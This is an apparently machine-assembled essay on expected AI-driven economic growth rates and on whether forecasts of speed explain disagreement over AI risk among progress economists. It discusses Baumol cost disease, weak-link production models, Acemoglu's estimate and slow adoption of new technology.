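# Expected Speed of AI-Driven Growth and the Split over AI Risk among Progress Economists

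## The progress movement and its disagreement over AI

Progress studies is a movement of economists, writers and technologists who want to know why living standards rise and how to make them rise faster. Its members agree that economic growth is good and that new technology has, on the whole, made human life much better, but they disagree about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Some doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe, or see no grounds for estimating the probability. Others value growth just as much but think the danger is real.

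Two economists illustrate the disagreement. Tyler Cowen of George Mason University, who helped to start the movement, complains in *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), on his blog Marginal Revolution, that few of the people who fear an AI catastrophe buy financial protection against one. He suggests they spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on contracts that pay out when share prices collapse. By contrast, Charles Jones, a growth theorist at Stanford, names cyberattacks, biological agents and autonomous weapons as possible catastrophic risks of transformative AI in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026). He calls the subject speculative but says it deserves serious attention.

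One explanation of the split is that people who expect AI to change the economy slowly discount the danger, while people who expect explosive growth, or very rapid gains in what AI can do, take it seriously. To test this explanation, we have to establish who these people are, what the growth numbers mean, and which of several kinds of speed is at issue.

### Who the progress economists are

In July 2019 Cowen and Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, published an essay in *The Atlantic* called "We Need a New Science of Progress". Cowen reprinted parts of it on Marginal Revolution in *We need a new science of progress* (2019). The two men used "progress" to mean the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advances that have raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. They complained that knowledge about it was scattered. Someone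 who wanted to know how best to pick and train talented students would have to read psychometrics, the sociology of networks, the history of creative clusters and personality psychology, fields whose experts seldom meet or publish together. Cowen and Collison wanted a discipline that joined up such work. Technology Liberation Front's *What is Progress Studies?* (2019) reproduces a passage in which they also hoped for "policies and prescriptions" that would produce more progress in future.

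Many academics objected that a large body of research already existed, a reaction the economist Diane Coyle (2019) described as a "flurry of righteous indignation". Cowen replied that he and Collison had acknowledged their predecessors in at least nine paragraphs, and had asked for the economics of innovation to have a larger place in economics. Still, the critics had a point, because growth theorists were working on the movement's central question long before it had a name. Much of the argument about AI also comes from their models. Progress economists, then, are economists and economically minded writers who study long-run growth and technological progress and want more of both, whether or not they use the label. Jones counts as one because of his growth theory.

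Institutions followed quickly. Collison's list of responses to the essay includes the online magazine *Works in Progress*, a newsletter on innovation research by the economist Matt Clancy, and pieces by the economist Eli Dourado and the writer Jason Crawford. Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney founded a think tank, the Institute for Progress, in 2021. Crawford's blog, *The Roots of Progress*, grew into the Roots of Progress Institute. *Progress Conference 2026* announced the institute's third gathering in Berkeley, an invitation-only event for about 400 guests in October 2026.

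The progress movement is a coalition. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, a June 2024 exchange of letters with Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, Crawford lists its members as libertarians who treat growth as a moral imperative, left-leaning "supply-side progressives", right-leaning advocates of "American dynamism", campaigners for more housing, reformers of research funding, and environmentalists who trust in technology. He writes that they all believe science, technology and growth are good and that the world should have more of them. People can share that belief and still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

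### The arithmetic of growth

Growth compounds because each year's increase builds on all earlier gains. At a yearly rate *g*, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. For low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives a good approximation. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and Jones notes that this growth has been remarkably steady. At that rate, income per person doubles every 35 years.

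| Yearly growth | Years to double | Output after 1 year (start = 100) | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 102 | 122 | 181 |
| 2.5% | 28 | 102.5 | 128 | 210 |
| 4% | 18 | 104 | 148 | 324 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 120 | 619 | about 24,000 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 130 | 1,379 | about 262,000 |

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) expects AI to raise annual growth by half a percentage point, from 2% to 2.5%, though he calls the half point "very much a guess". If two countries start with equal incomes and grow at these two rates, the faster one is about 0.5% richer after one year. For a household with an income of 60,000 dollars, that is a difference of 300 dollars, and ordinary booms and slowdowns move incomes by more than that. The gap grows to 5% after ten years, 16% after thirty, 28% after fifty and 63% after a century. Cowen concludes that compounding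 makes the world very different after a few decades, but that most people need not notice large changes from one year to the next.

Explosive growth is at the other end of the table. *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate between Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, then associate director of the research group Epoch, uses Besiroglu's definition: growth at least ten times the yearly rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. Clancy pointed out that ten years of growth at 20% would bring about as much progress as ninety years at the usual 2%, and that ninety years was enough to get from covered wagons to rocket ships. At 30%, the economy would grow to nearly four times its size between a child's birth and her starting school at five.

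Serious forecasters estimate that AI might add anywhere from 0.1% to 30% to growth each year over the coming decade, according to the survey of published estimates in AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

### Capability, diffusion and growth

People who argue about how fast AI is moving may be talking about any of three things.

Capability speed is how fast AI systems gain the ability to do tasks, whether or not anyone uses them for those tasks. Diffusion is the spread of AI into use by firms, governments and households. Growth speed is how fast measured output, or gross domestic product (GDP), rises each year.

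Medical imaging shows how far AI's capability can run ahead of its adoption and its effect on growth. AI already reads scans more accurately than most radiologists, as AI Frontiers points out. But a hospital that wants to rely on it still has to deal with device regulation, malpractice liability, insurance codes and credentialing boards, which determine how quickly the technology spreads. Even if every hospital adopted it, the effect on GDP would depend on the task's share of the economy. If an activity accounts for 1% of output and doubles its production over ten years at unchanged prices, total output ends up 1% higher, which adds about a tenth of a percentage point to growth each year.

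Computing is a larger example of the same pattern. A desktop computer today is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, according to a comparison by Jones discussed in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Over those fifty years, American growth stayed at about 2%. Capability can therefore rise very steeply for half a century while the growth rate stays flat. AI may not follow the same pattern, since computers took over only some mental tasks and AI may take over nearly all of them.

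Cowen is the clearest example of someone who expects that combination. When OpenAI released its model o3 in April 2025, he wrote in *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), on Marginal Revolution, that he thought it was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. He also wrote that such an arrival is "not much of a social event per se", because people would need a long time to use it properly. He recounted in *The Free Press* that when a friend asked him in the summer of 2026 what could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI, he answered, "Not much." Yet his growth forecast hardly moved during more than a year of rapid advances in the models. According to the summary of his May 2026 keynote in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he expected human bottlenecks to limit AI's effect to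 raising growth from about 2% to about 2.5%, the same half point as in February 2025.

Many others share his view. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the median respondent in each of five groups, including academic economists and employees of AI companies, expects substantial gains in AI capability by 2030 and growth of 2.5% a year.

Some writers use "takeoff" to mean a rapid rise in what AI systems can do, while others use it to mean a rapid rise in GDP. Cowen's essay on why takeoff will be slow is about GDP rather than technical progress, and his last point is that none of his reasons depend on pessimism about the models.

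### What each explanation predicts

Expected speed might explain the split over AI risk because people have time to notice and correct faults in a slow transition but may not in a fast one. If beliefs about speed drive the disagreement, three things should be true. A person's forecast of growth or capability should predict fairly well how worried they are about risk. People who change their minds about speed should also change their minds about risk. And people who share the same values should still disagree about risk, with those who expect faster change being more worried.

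A person who revises a growth forecast and then a risk estimate provides better evidence of which belief affects the other than a correlation across people does. The correlation could arise because some background trait produces both beliefs, or because people who dislike talk of doom adopt forecasts of slow growth to justify that dislike.

The hypothesis also has to specify whether it concerns the speed of economic growth or the speed of capability gains. Cowen expects fast capability gains but slow growth, and he is not one of the worriers. He fits the hypothesis if it concerns growth but is a counterexample if it concerns capabilities. Someone who chose the measure for each person after learning that person's views could make nearly everyone fit.

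The main rival explanation for the split is a difference in values. In 2021 Crawford asked why his movement disagreed with people who work on existential risk (XR), the risk of human extinction or unrecoverable collapse. Many of those people belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. In his post *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*, Crawford compares humanity to travelers in a car on a highway. Both camps want to make the trip, and to go faster as long as the car doesn't crash. The EA/XR camp wants a better grip on the steering wheel before anyone accelerates, while the progress camp thinks the car is already slowing down, so it wants to press the pedal and treats steering as secondary.

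One reply attributed the difference to how much the far future counts. It estimated that delay loses about 1% of the future's potential value every ten million years. At that rate, a century's delay would lose one ten-millionth of the total, and even a tiny cut in the chance of extinction would be worth the wait. Crawford gives delay much more weight in his own post, arguing that if faster progress could end poverty a century earlier, failing to speed up is itself close to a global catastrophe. Two people could therefore agree on every forecast and still disagree about delay, as the values explanation holds.

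Strictly, though, people's values should not change their estimate of a risk, only how much that risk matters to them and what they would give up to lower it. So a fair test has to record both each person's estimate of the risk and the response they prefer. In the 2024 letters, for example, Crawford accepts that AI creates risks and wants thorough testing before release and defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, but he opposes licences for chips or training runs.

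Another participant in the 2021 thread gave a reason to doubt that values explain the whole disagreement. This writer granted that the strongest case for putting progress first would rest on caring mainly about people now alive. But by the writer's own estimates of catastrophic risk, work on AI and biological risks did more good per unit of effort even for those people, so the conclusion depended on the estimates. The two camps might still differ about risk for reasons unrelated to how fast they expect AI-driven growth to be. Max Daniel's 2021 comparison, *Progress studies vs longtermist EA*, lists ethical views and lower risk estimates separately as possible sources of the difference.

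A remark by the columnist Matthew Yglesias also counts against expected speed as the sole cause of the disagreement. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) reports that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him bullish investment advice, along the lines of "buy Nvidia". AI enthusiasts would give the same advice. If both groups expect a boom, they must disagree about something other than the pace of AI.

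A third possibility is that people apply different standards of proof. Crawford reports that his side tends to invoke Knightian uncertainty, in which there are too many unknowns to assign an honest probability, and so declines to put a number on AI doom. Collier objects that the arguments for concern mostly start from existing technologies and concern the next few years or decades, and that calling the outcome unknowable is itself a strong claim. In *Science and speculation*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) sees merit in the more cautious standard but fears its consequences. She observes that both courts and science exclude evidence that would persuade a sensible person. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and the first report of the UN's climate panel came ninety-four years later. If standards of proof drive the split, people with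 the same forecasts and values will still disagree, and experiments or incidents will persuade doubters where arguments did not.

Standards of proof could also shape the growth forecasts, which would make the speed hypothesis hard to test. Assuming AI that can do most or all human tasks, Clancy put the chance of explosive growth at 10% to 20%, while Besiroglu put it at 65%. Near the end of their debate, Clancy traced his doubts to a general distrust of "the tools of pure reason" where data are scarce, and he said the same distrust was behind his scepticism about the transformative power of AI. Someone with this distrust could both forecast slow growth and discount an AI catastrophe, without either belief having led to the other.

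## How unautomated work limits growth

Growth theory gives one reason to forecast slow growth. When machines make some kinds of work far more productive and leave others unchanged, the unchanged work takes up a growing share of the economy and slows overall growth. The economist William Baumol described this in the 1960s, and Jones, Cowen and Dourado all use versions of his argument to explain why AI might raise growth less than its abilities suggest.

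### Baumol cost disease

Coey (2025) illustrates the cost disease with two goods, houses and computer code. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, people want houses and code in equal amounts, and extra code is worthless without a house to go with it. At first, each worker can make one unit of either good, so 50 build houses and 50 write code. Then AI makes programmers more productive, but not builders. If everyone kept their jobs, the economy would have more code than anyone wanted, so programmers move into construction until the two quantities match again.

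| Code per programmer | Builders | Programmers | Output of each good | Yearly growth if code productivity rises 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 10% |
| 10 | 91 | 9 | 91 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 99 | 1 | 99 | 0.2% |

With a fixed workforce, the economy grows at the average of the sectors' productivity growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. Construction contributes nothing because its productivity doesn't grow. Code contributes its 20% productivity growth multiplied by its share of spending, which shrinks from a half to a hundredth because the price of code falls faster than the quantity rises. A hundredfold improvement in programming roughly doubles the economy, and a further millionfold improvement would add about 1%.

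The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* illustrates the mechanism with familiar prices, drawing on a book by Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok. Technology made televisions and food cheap and raised wages in general. But cheaper goods could not substitute for nurses or teachers, and hospitals and schools found few ways to get more out of each hour of work, so their prices rose and they took a larger share of people's incomes. The essay also cites historical research by Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, who found that uneven innovation across sectors has slowed American productivity growth.

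All of this depends on people being unwilling to substitute code for housing. Economists measure that willingness by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which people raise their use of code relative to housing when the relative price of code falls by 1%. In the example, σ is zero. When σ is below one, people spend a shrinking share of their income on the good that gets cheaper, and workers move into the slow sector. When σ is above one, people spend a growing share on that good, and the fast sector raises average growth.

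Coey's best reply is that innovation can change the elasticity. As a slow sector becomes more expensive, inventors can earn more by finding substitutes for what it produces. Baumol's standard example of stagnant work was a live string quartet performance, and he acknowledged that recordings and broadcasts later became close substitutes for it.

Coey also argues that living standards could rise enormously while GDP stagnates, as happened with lighting, where the statistics missed most of the benefit. His own two-good economy doesn't show this, since welfare and GDP both double. For welfare to grow much faster than GDP, people's tastes have to change as they get richer, or statisticians have to miss new goods and better quality. Coey mentions both conditions, and AI could well meet them.

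### The weak-link model

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same logic to tasks instead of sectors. A weak link is a task that output cannot do without and that improves slowly. Written as a sum over tasks, their production function is:

Y = Z × [ Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ − 1)), with σ < 1

Here Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task *i* that gets done, αᵢ is the weight of that task, and Z stands for everything else that affects productivity. Either machines or people can do a task:

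Yᵢ = (machine productivity × machines) + (human productivity × people)

Within a single task, a machine can replace a person completely, so firms use whichever is cheaper. But one task is a poor substitute for another. A robot may take over all the spray-painting in a car plant, but extra paint can't make up for a missing engine. Because σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below one, the exponent on each task is negative. A task that machines do in infinite quantity therefore drops out of the sum, and the other tasks keep total output finite.

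At σ = 0.5 both exponents equal −1, and the formula simplifies to Y = Z / Σ(αᵢ/Yᵢ). Suppose Z and every Yᵢ start at 1, so output is 1, and AI then takes over tasks that make up 30% of costs while the other 70% stay unchanged. If AI doubles the output of its tasks, total output rises to 1/(0.15 + 0.7), or 1.18. A tenfold increase gives 1/(0.03 + 0.7), or 1.37. Because the other tasks don't improve, even unlimited output from AI's tasks would raise total output only to 1/0.7, or 1.43, a one-time gain of 43%.

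Bottlenecks limit how far output can rise, but growth along the way depends on how fast automation happens. A 43% gain adds about 1.2% a year if it is spread over thirty years and about 3.6% if spread over ten. If it took two years, it would add almost 20% a year, and then growth would drop back to its old rate. Two economists who agree on which tasks will resist AI can therefore differ threefold about its effect on growth over the next decade. Sustained explosive growth would require far more automation. Growing 20% a year for a decade multiplies output by 6.2, and at this elasticity AI would have to make 84% of all tasks free to achieve that without other sources of growth.

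Jones and Tonetti's calculation makes the gain look small because it holds the amount of every other task fixed, as if the displaced workers stayed at home. If those workers and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, output would still be capped, but at roughly double its starting level (1/0.49).

The elasticity, σ, matters even more. Jones and Tonetti's general formula for the gain is (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where *s* is the share of costs that falls to zero. The table gives output as a multiple of its starting level.

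| Tasks that AI makes free, by share of costs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (all software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 30% | 1.17 | 1.43 | 2.9 |
| 33% (Jones and Tonetti's figure for cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At σ = 1 every entry would be infinite. Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3. Most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, but Jones and Tonetti argue that σ should be lower than those estimates because they also reflect firms' freedom to hand new tasks to machines. They also cite the history of computing. The share of income that businesses pay for computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, despite the enormous rise in computing power. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have grown.

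Jones and Tonetti also estimate that machines improve at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people do, so growth comes mainly from automating more tasks. If businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, at least 87% of the later growth in American total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labour and capital combined, would not have happened. They measured the spread of automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines performed in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation were half what ChatGPT reported, the machines' estimated minimum advantage across private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

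In their projections, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop: automation speeds up research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Jones's slides for a Stanford talk in May 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), give 13% for 2040. In this faster case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. With such tasks, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the slower case, the paths with and without permanent human tasks look identical for 75 years, so we could not tell which one we were on from the next few decades of growth figures.

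Critics mostly accept the arithmetic but dispute the pace. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come sooner than Jones allows. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that a new idea in the model improves machines for every task at once, whereas real firms have strong reasons to aim their research at whichever bottleneck costs them most. The model also has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow as fast as investment allowed, and slow-growing human labour is the main limit on its growth. Coey admits that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes recent work that takes a step in that direction, with a model in which growth can run away despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast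 enough.

Physical work is the bottleneck most likely to last. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara 2025) gives an example in which replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of mental work. If computing power grows 22% a year, machines can do all the mental work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. These numbers are rough and illustrative, and the long wait depends largely on the assumed growth rate. If computing power doubled every year, the 92 years would shrink to 27.

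### Cowen's half-point forecast

Cowen's February 2025 essay combines the cost disease and weak links with several arguments from experience. He starts from the view that much of the economy already responds slowly to anything new, especially government and the sectors it subsidises. He once told someone who works in AI that the way to convince them of this was to have them sit in on a university faculty senate meeting. As AI makes the efficient sectors cheaper, the slow ones grow as a share of GDP.

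Cowen estimated that 40% to 50% of American GDP, including government, higher education, health care and nonprofits, will be very slow to adjust to AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*). He gave this as his reason for keeping his half-point growth estimate while some people in Silicon Valley predict growth of 20% or 40%.

Sluggish sectors alone can't explain a forecast this low. Suppose 45% of the economy gains nothing from AI. The other 55% would then need to speed up by only 0.9 points a year to raise overall growth by half a point. If that part sped up by 10 points, total growth would at first rise by 5.5 points. So Cowen must also expect slow progress in the rest of the economy. He confirmed this in Sana's interview *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, where he said that few parts of the economy are free of bottlenecks,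 though he counted coding as an important exception. As a precedent, he cited better software and inventory management, which raised American productivity growth by about half a point between 1995 and 1998. He said AI is far better than that software, but he thinks human adoption sets the limit.

Bottlenecks also matter more as AI improves. Cowen writes that if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the constraint would be how fast the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them. He also mentions slow adopters, hostile employees and energy shortages, and notes that new technologies have usually spread more slowly than experts expected.

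Cowen takes a more extreme version of this point from the O-ring model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In Michael Kremer's original 1993 model, the qualities of the steps are multiplied together. Ten steps done 99% right preserve about 90% of a product's value, but if one of them drops to 50%, the product keeps only 46%. In Cowen's version, the worst performer sets the result, as when a basketball team keeps scoring past its opponents' weakest defender. He argues that humans will soon be the worst performers, so most of the extra intelligence in a better model will be wasted when it works with people. The worked example above partly supports him. Once AI had raised its tasks' output tenfold, unlimited further improvement raised the total only from 1.37 to 1.43.

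In the interview, Sana's founder Joel Hellermark gave Cowen the obvious reply that AI could replace the human, using call centres as his example. Cowen agreed that AI would automate call centres much more fully in under ten years, but said they are a small part of the economy and that progress will come slowly, sector by sector. He expects some sectors to run on AI alone, but not most of the economy in the next 20 or 30 years. Kremer's version is also more favourable to AI than Cowen's, because when the steps of production multiply together, improving any step still raises output and also raises the reward for fixing the weakest one.

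Cowen then notes that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, which suggests to him that adding intelligence to the economy does not raise productivity dramatically. He expects readers to object that superintelligent machines lie far outside the human range, and answers that the O-ring logic still applies except where a machine works alone. A bigger weakness is that the wage comparison measures what one person gains from being cleverer, while AI would also increase the number of clever workers. Jones's slides describe a scenario with billions of virtual research assistants running 100 times faster than people. Wages also do not capture what an inventor's ideas are worth to everyone else.

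Finally, Cowen points out that growth has long stayed close to 2% a year. He admits that he can't explain why, and advises anyone else who can't to distrust forecasts far from that rate. Jones suggests in his slides that great inventions such as electricity and semiconductors may have kept growth from slowing, in which case AI might merely prolong the trend. But growth has accelerated before, since even The Gradient's sceptical essay concedes that it was once much closer to zero. Jones and Tonetti calibrate their model to decades of stable American growth, yet growth accelerates in both of their simulations.

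None of these arguments yields a number, so Cowen's forecast of half a point is a judgement. The arguments do not rest on doubts about the technology, as he says his optimism about AI's abilities matches the weighted average of what he hears from people in the field. He told Hellermark he would revise the forecast immediately if he saw inefficient institutions working as hard as they could to integrate AI, which he considers highly unlikely.

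### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, does derive a number, and it is far below Cowen's. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (*Economic Policy*, 2025), he estimates that AI will raise TFP by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. The figure was 0.71% in an early draft that Cowen discussed on Marginal Revolution in 2024. Cowen remarked that 0.71 percentage points a year would have been plausible to him, but Acemoglu meant the total for the decade.

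Under Hulten's theorem, a small improvement in one activity raises total productivity by the size of the improvement multiplied by that activity's share of the economy. Acemoglu therefore multiplies the share of GDP from tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. As *Contra Acemoglu on AI* explains, he derives the share from a 2023 study that counted about 20% of tasks as exposed to AI and a 2024 study that found firms could profitably automate 23% of exposed tasks. Multiplying these figures gives 4.6% of the economy, so a total productivity gain of 0.66% implies an average cost saving of about 14%.

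Several assumptions keep the result low. One is that AI reaches less than a twentieth of the economy in ten years. The assumed cost savings come from studies of early generative AI, and Acemoglu lowered the estimate in his draft to less than 0.55% because he expects smaller savings on complex tasks that depend on context. The formula also has no term for faster research, which drives the acceleration in Jones and Tonetti's model. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* mainly objects to this sort of omission, arguing that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but sets aside the most important channels.

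Estimates vary widely with the inputs used. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) found in experiments with professional tasks that each year of progress in leading AI models cut completion times by 8%. Extending that trend for a decade yields a productivity gain of about 20%, thirty times Acemoglu's.

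That is probably too high for this method. It assumes every exposed task is worth automating, which alone makes the estimate more than four times as large as Acemoglu's. It also uses a productivity factor of 1.75 in place of the cost saving in his formula, which can't exceed 1 because no firm can save more than the whole cost of a task. If AI made the labour in all the exposed tasks free, the formula would give about 11% over the decade, or roughly one percentage point a year. This is still seventeen times Acemoglu's estimate and twice Cowen's.

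### Dourado on housing, energy and health care

In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), Dourado asked what would happen if AI changed everything except the economy. He began with Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The internet and smartphones followed, but American productivity still grew slowly except between 1995 and 2005. Dourado argues that digital technology did not address the worst problems in the biggest sectors, and he expects that AI won't either.

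Dourado argues that housing costs in big cities are driven by land-use rules, which local politics decides. Even with the internet, American estate agents still took nearly 6% of the price of most homes. In energy, solar farms and transmission lines on federal land face years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits. Transport has similar political obstacles. In health care, the cost of a clinical trial has risen from 10,000 to 500,000 dollars per patient, mostly because of dysfunction in the industry. According to The Gradient, these four sectors make up more than a third of American GDP. Media, the one industry that Dourado was sure AI would disrupt, is perhaps 2% of the world economy. He already had about a million times more to watch and read than he did as a child in the 1980s, and he doubted that another millionfold increase would change his life at all.

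Dourado describes a way around one of these bottlenecks. If a few pills can replace an operation, patients no longer need the highly trained people who perform it, and productivity rises even if surgery gets no faster. AI could find many such substitutes, but each new drug must first go through the clinical trials he complains about. Cowen expects most of the medical benefit to arrive over about 40 years. He thinks health care could grow to 30% or 40% of GDP, which would hold down measured growth even as people lived much longer.

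In another reply, from the LessWrong discussion *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, one participant grants that the big sectors may stagnate but argues that the semiconductor industry could become the main driver of faster growth by itself. The participant estimates that this would happen around 2040 if the industry grew 30% a year, or around 2030 if it grew 100% a year. Total spending on chips would have to outpace the rest of the economy for years, but the share of income going to computers has fallen since 2000. The participant expects AI to reverse that decline by creating new things to buy, such as personal assistants and therapists.

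## How slow adoption and institutions delay growth

Even when AI can do a task, output doesn't rise until somebody lets it do the task and reorganises the surrounding work. The weak-link bottlenecks in the previous section limit how rich an economy can become while people still have to do certain tasks. Slow adoption delays when the economy reaches that limit without changing the limit itself.

Economists who expect AI to spread slowly think firms will adopt it one after another. As the weak-link example showed, a one-time gain spread over decades adds little to growth in any single year. If every firm instead waited ten years and then adopted AI together, output would stand still for a decade and jump in a single year.

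### From capability to measured output

An AI model that can read insurance claims as well as the staff who decide what to pay is a capability. To turn it into a product, a developer has to connect it to the insurer's records, find out how often it makes mistakes, and settle who pays for them. For the product to be adopted, managers have to buy it, regulators may have to approve it, and the staff have to use it, though some will fear for their jobs.

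Reorganisation comes next and can take longest. If every claim still waits two weeks for a manager's signature, cutting the reading time from an hour to a minute barely speeds up payment. Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, says in IBTimes UK's *Box CEO Aaron Levie Warns AI Could Create 10X Productivity Gap* (2026) that teams could produce up to ten times as much if they redesign their work around AI. Levie sells AI tools to businesses, so the number deserves suspicion, but his claim that the gain depends on redesigning work is more credible.

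The last stage is measured output. If the insurer dismisses half its claims staff and pays the same number of claims, its output per hour rises at once, but GDP rises only when the dismissed workers produce something elsewhere. Messer (2026) argues in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that the productivity figures won't show the AI boom until companies stop cutting costs and start building. This argument is convincing for GDP but less so for productivity, which successful cost-cutting raises immediately. If AI had already let firms do the same work with far fewer people, the productivity statistics would probably show it.

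### Electricity, computers and other precedents

Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam in American factories until about 1920. The economic historian Paul David explained the lag in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one big engine through shafts and belts, so owners packed the machines onto several floors around it. Many early adopters of electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which gained them little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could lay out a single-storey building to suit the flow of work, but few owners would tear down a sound factory to build one.

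Computers took about 25 years to contribute visibly to productivity. Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, and Liang Jie (2026), in *谁想体验一把集体失业？* ("Who wants to experience mass unemployment?"), dates the first visible contribution to the mid-1990s. The eventual gain was moderate. Coyle writes in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that broadband added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s.

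Telephone companies took nearly a century to replace hand-operated switchboards with automatic ones, according to AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction*. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. That average includes many poor countries, so it overstates the wait in a country like the United States. Comin and Hobijn also found that newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

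People who predicted social change directly from technological trends have a poor record. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 (Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025). According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's theory of accelerating returns implied American growth of at least 3.5% a year from about 2002. Computing kept improving as he expected, but growth averaged about 2%.

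Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society are mostly disagreements about how technology changes history, and only secondarily about AI. The historical record of adoption lags is compatible with both sides. Unlike the electric motor, which could not redesign the factory, AI can do some of the work of its own adoption. For example, an AI agent can write the code that connects it to an insurer's records. But it still can't take legal responsibility for a wrong decision or make a manager give up the right to sign off on decisions.

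### Ten times as many drug candidates

Cowen's example of a large increase in good ideas for drugs shows how an institution can limit the pace of progress. Suppose hospitals and companies can test 100 drug candidates a year, and a tenth prove safe and effective, which is close to the industry's record. Patients then get ten new drugs a year. If AI produces 1,000 equally good candidates, but there are only enough volunteers, doctors and money for 100 trials a year, patients still get ten.

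AI could help by improving drug candidates rather than increasing their number. If companies could pick drugs that succeed 30% of the time, the same 100 trials would yield 30 drugs, but a tenfold gain would require every candidate to succeed.

Clinical trials also take time, even when many run at once. A drug commonly takes most of a decade to go from its first human trial to approval, partly because researchers have to wait to see its effects on patients. Most drugs that AI designs in 2026 would therefore reach the market in the mid-2030s. Until then, even a revolution in drug discovery would add little to medicine sales or lifespans.

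Governments can shorten these delays. American regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* cites a prediction that once AI designs cures for obesity and similar conditions, public demand will force the FDA to change within five years. The vaccine shows that faster approval is possible, but conditions were favourable. Governments were paying for speed in an emergency, and so many people were catching the virus that trials produced results within months. Trials of a drug to slow dementia would take years, even if regulators approved it immediately afterwards.

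### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

Ben Moll of the London School of Economics and Alex Imas of Google DeepMind believe an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, citing OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Yet in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4% to 5% a much more reasonable baseline, though they stress the uncertainty and decline to call it a forecast. That baseline is still bold, since it implies an extra two to three percentage points of growth a year, compared with Cowen's half point.

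They advise people to decide first how much richer they expect the world to be in 15 years, then work out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes only 4.7% growth a year. They add that growth won't jump overnight, so later years would have to make up for slow early ones. The last column of the table shows how fast growth would later need to be if it stays at 2% for the first five years.

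| Income after 15 years (today = 1) | Steady yearly growth needed | Growth needed in years 6 to 15 after five years at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7% | 6.1% |
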